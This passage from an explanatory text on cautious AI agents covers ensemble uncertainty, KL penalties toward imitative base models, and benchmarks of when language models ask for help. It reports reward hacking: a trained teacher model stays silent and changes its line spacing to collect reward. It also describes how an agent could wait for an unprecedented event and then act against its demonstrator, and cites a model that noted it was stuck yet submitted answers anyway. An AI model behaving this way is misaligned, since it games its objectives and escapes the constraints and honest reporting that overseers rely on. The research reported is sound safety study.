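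Estimating long-term value is harder still, because the network's target for one state includes its own estimate for the next state. The random function added to maintain disagreement therefore becomes part of the target and acts like noise in the reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues fixed this by training separate parts of the network for reward and uncertainty. They also found that networks trained on a constantly changing exploration target gradually lost the ability to learn, and countered this by regularly mixing in new random weights.

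With all three repairs, their agent explored more of the environment than every other method in two of three tests without rewards, and matched the best of them in the third. It also scored highest on two robot tasks with rewards. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as using clipped estimates, explored poorly in all three reward-free tests. Diaz-Bone and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on random variation in its actions, so the result does not isolate the effect of pessimism.

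These experiments tested only optimistic agents, which miss discoveries when their uncertainty estimates are too low. For a cautious agent, the same error can cause an accident. Suppose the van has crossed a bridge many times at 10°C and at −15°C, when the surface was dry, but never near freezing, when black ice forms. Its networks all fit nearly the same straight line between the two temperatures, so near freezing they predict a cost of 0.02 and disagree by only 0.005. If the van adds five times the disagreement, its pessimistic estimate is 0.045, well below a limit of 0.1, and it drives onto the ice. If the disagreement had been 0.05, reflecting the lack of data near freezing, the estimate would have been 0.27 and the van would have stayed off the bridge.

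Adding more pessimism is a poor remedy for this because it also stops the van from exploring places where its estimates are sound. The van would have to multiply the disagreement by 16 to refuse the icy bridge. At that setting, it would also refuse a street with the same predicted cost and a disagreement of 0.01, even though it could have explored that street at the old setting.

Wendl and colleagues report that network disagreement was reliable enough in their tasks, and that SOOPER stayed within budget even when they added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum control input. These results are encouraging for similar robots. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tested with compact measurements, such as positions and speeds, and left camera images to future work.

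### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers of language models use another form of caution. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further by reinforcement learning while penalising it for departing from the base model. The idea is that if people would hardly ever do some harmful thing, a model that stays close to an imitation of them should hardly ever do it either.

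The usual measure of departure from the base model is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the agent always does something to which the base model gives probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p), in units called nats. A divergence of ten nats allows the agent to always do something to which the base model gives a probability of one in 22,000. Behaviour with zero probability under the base model would make the divergence infinite, so the penalty would be an excellent safeguard if the base model were a perfect copy of a trusted person.

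Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imperfect copy can undo this protection. Suppose a careful driver never runs a red light, but an imitator that has watched a limited number of trips assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to running one. An agent that always runs red lights then receives a penalty of 6.9 nats when measured against the imitator, although the penalty would be infinite if measured against the driver.

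The problem is worse in new situations, because a good imitator has to allow for the possibility that the driver would behave quite differently after, say, the first snowfall. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, and their argument uses the same kind of copy as the precedent theorem's proof. Each model of the driver has a copy that behaves identically until some event E and maximizes reward afterward. Until E happens, the data cannot make the copy less probable relative to the original. If the copy takes 30 extra bits to describe, the agent can wait for E and then follow the copy for the rest of its life while diverging from the imitator by a total of about 21 nats. An improbable copy made the 2020 agent more cautious, but here it lets the agent do things the demonstrator never would.

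More training data hardly helps. It only raises the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, as the base model. It wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher could depart from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

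With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. By then the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it used the silence strategy only some of the time.

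| Comparison, judged by GPT-3.5-turbo | Less optimised teacher judged better |
|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations contained a teacher who kept silent like this. So the agent stayed close to the base model while moving further from the people the base model imitates. In longer conversations with the same budget, silence was at least as common, although the average penalty per token was lower. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the per-token average.

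The experiment only partly supports the theorem, because a silent teacher is harmless, the agent was far too weak to wait for an unprecedented event and exploit it, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. But it does show the central step, in which reinforcement learning finds a simple behaviour that the imitator did not rule out and makes it routine.

They propose using a pessimistic imitator as the base model. This imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested on a travel agent's clients, gives each action its lowest plausible probability. If three models of the driver give running a red light probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, an ordinary imitator would assign it about 0.001 and the pessimistic one would assign it 0. As long as the true model of the driver stays in the plausible set, an agent is at least as close to the driver as it is to the pessimistic imitator. A designer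 can therefore use the penalty as if it measured distance from the real driver.

An agent trained this way would have to ask for help whenever the models' predictions differ so much that no action is acceptable. It might also be less capable, because it could not depart far from human behaviour. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a language model. Cohen and colleagues think several networks might approximate the plausible set, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. Diaz-Bone and colleagues' results suggest such an argument would be hard to make.

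### Do language models know when to ask?

An agent that has to ask for help also needs to notice when it should. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each. A database question might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The models could ask a simulated colleague questions, but it answered only those about the missing or muddled facts. The table gives the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

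| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, model has to ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, model has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and built on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect it, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are out of date, but the two kinds of failure still need different remedies. Better uncertainty estimates would help a model detect a gap, but wouldn't stop it from answering after it had detected one.

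Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask useful questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one, and a bonus for finding more of the gaps. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. This result is more hopeful than the one Danesh and colleagues obtained with game-playing and robot agents, though those agents had no access to the expert during training.

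The model found many gaps only after it had started work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could open the database, but 11% when it could only read the task. Finding gaps late is fine for a database query, which can be run again, but it is too late to ask questions once a van has entered the water.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) separated a model's decision to ask for help from its estimate of how likely it is to be right. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a person, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. They tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Even when told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the models had very different thresholds. Some acted at just over 50%, and others asked for help even when they were more than 90%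 likely to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

Without that information, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the cases tested. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates for particular kinds of case were up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained one small model to compare the expected costs step by step. When given its likely accuracy, the model made the right decision in every test except one exact tie, including on a type of task it had not trained on. Without that figure, it was right only about 84% of the time because it made one up, though it reasoned correctly from there. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a regret bound for a weaker model that hands over to a stronger one, but this bound also depends on how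 well the weaker model's confidence matches its actual chance of success.
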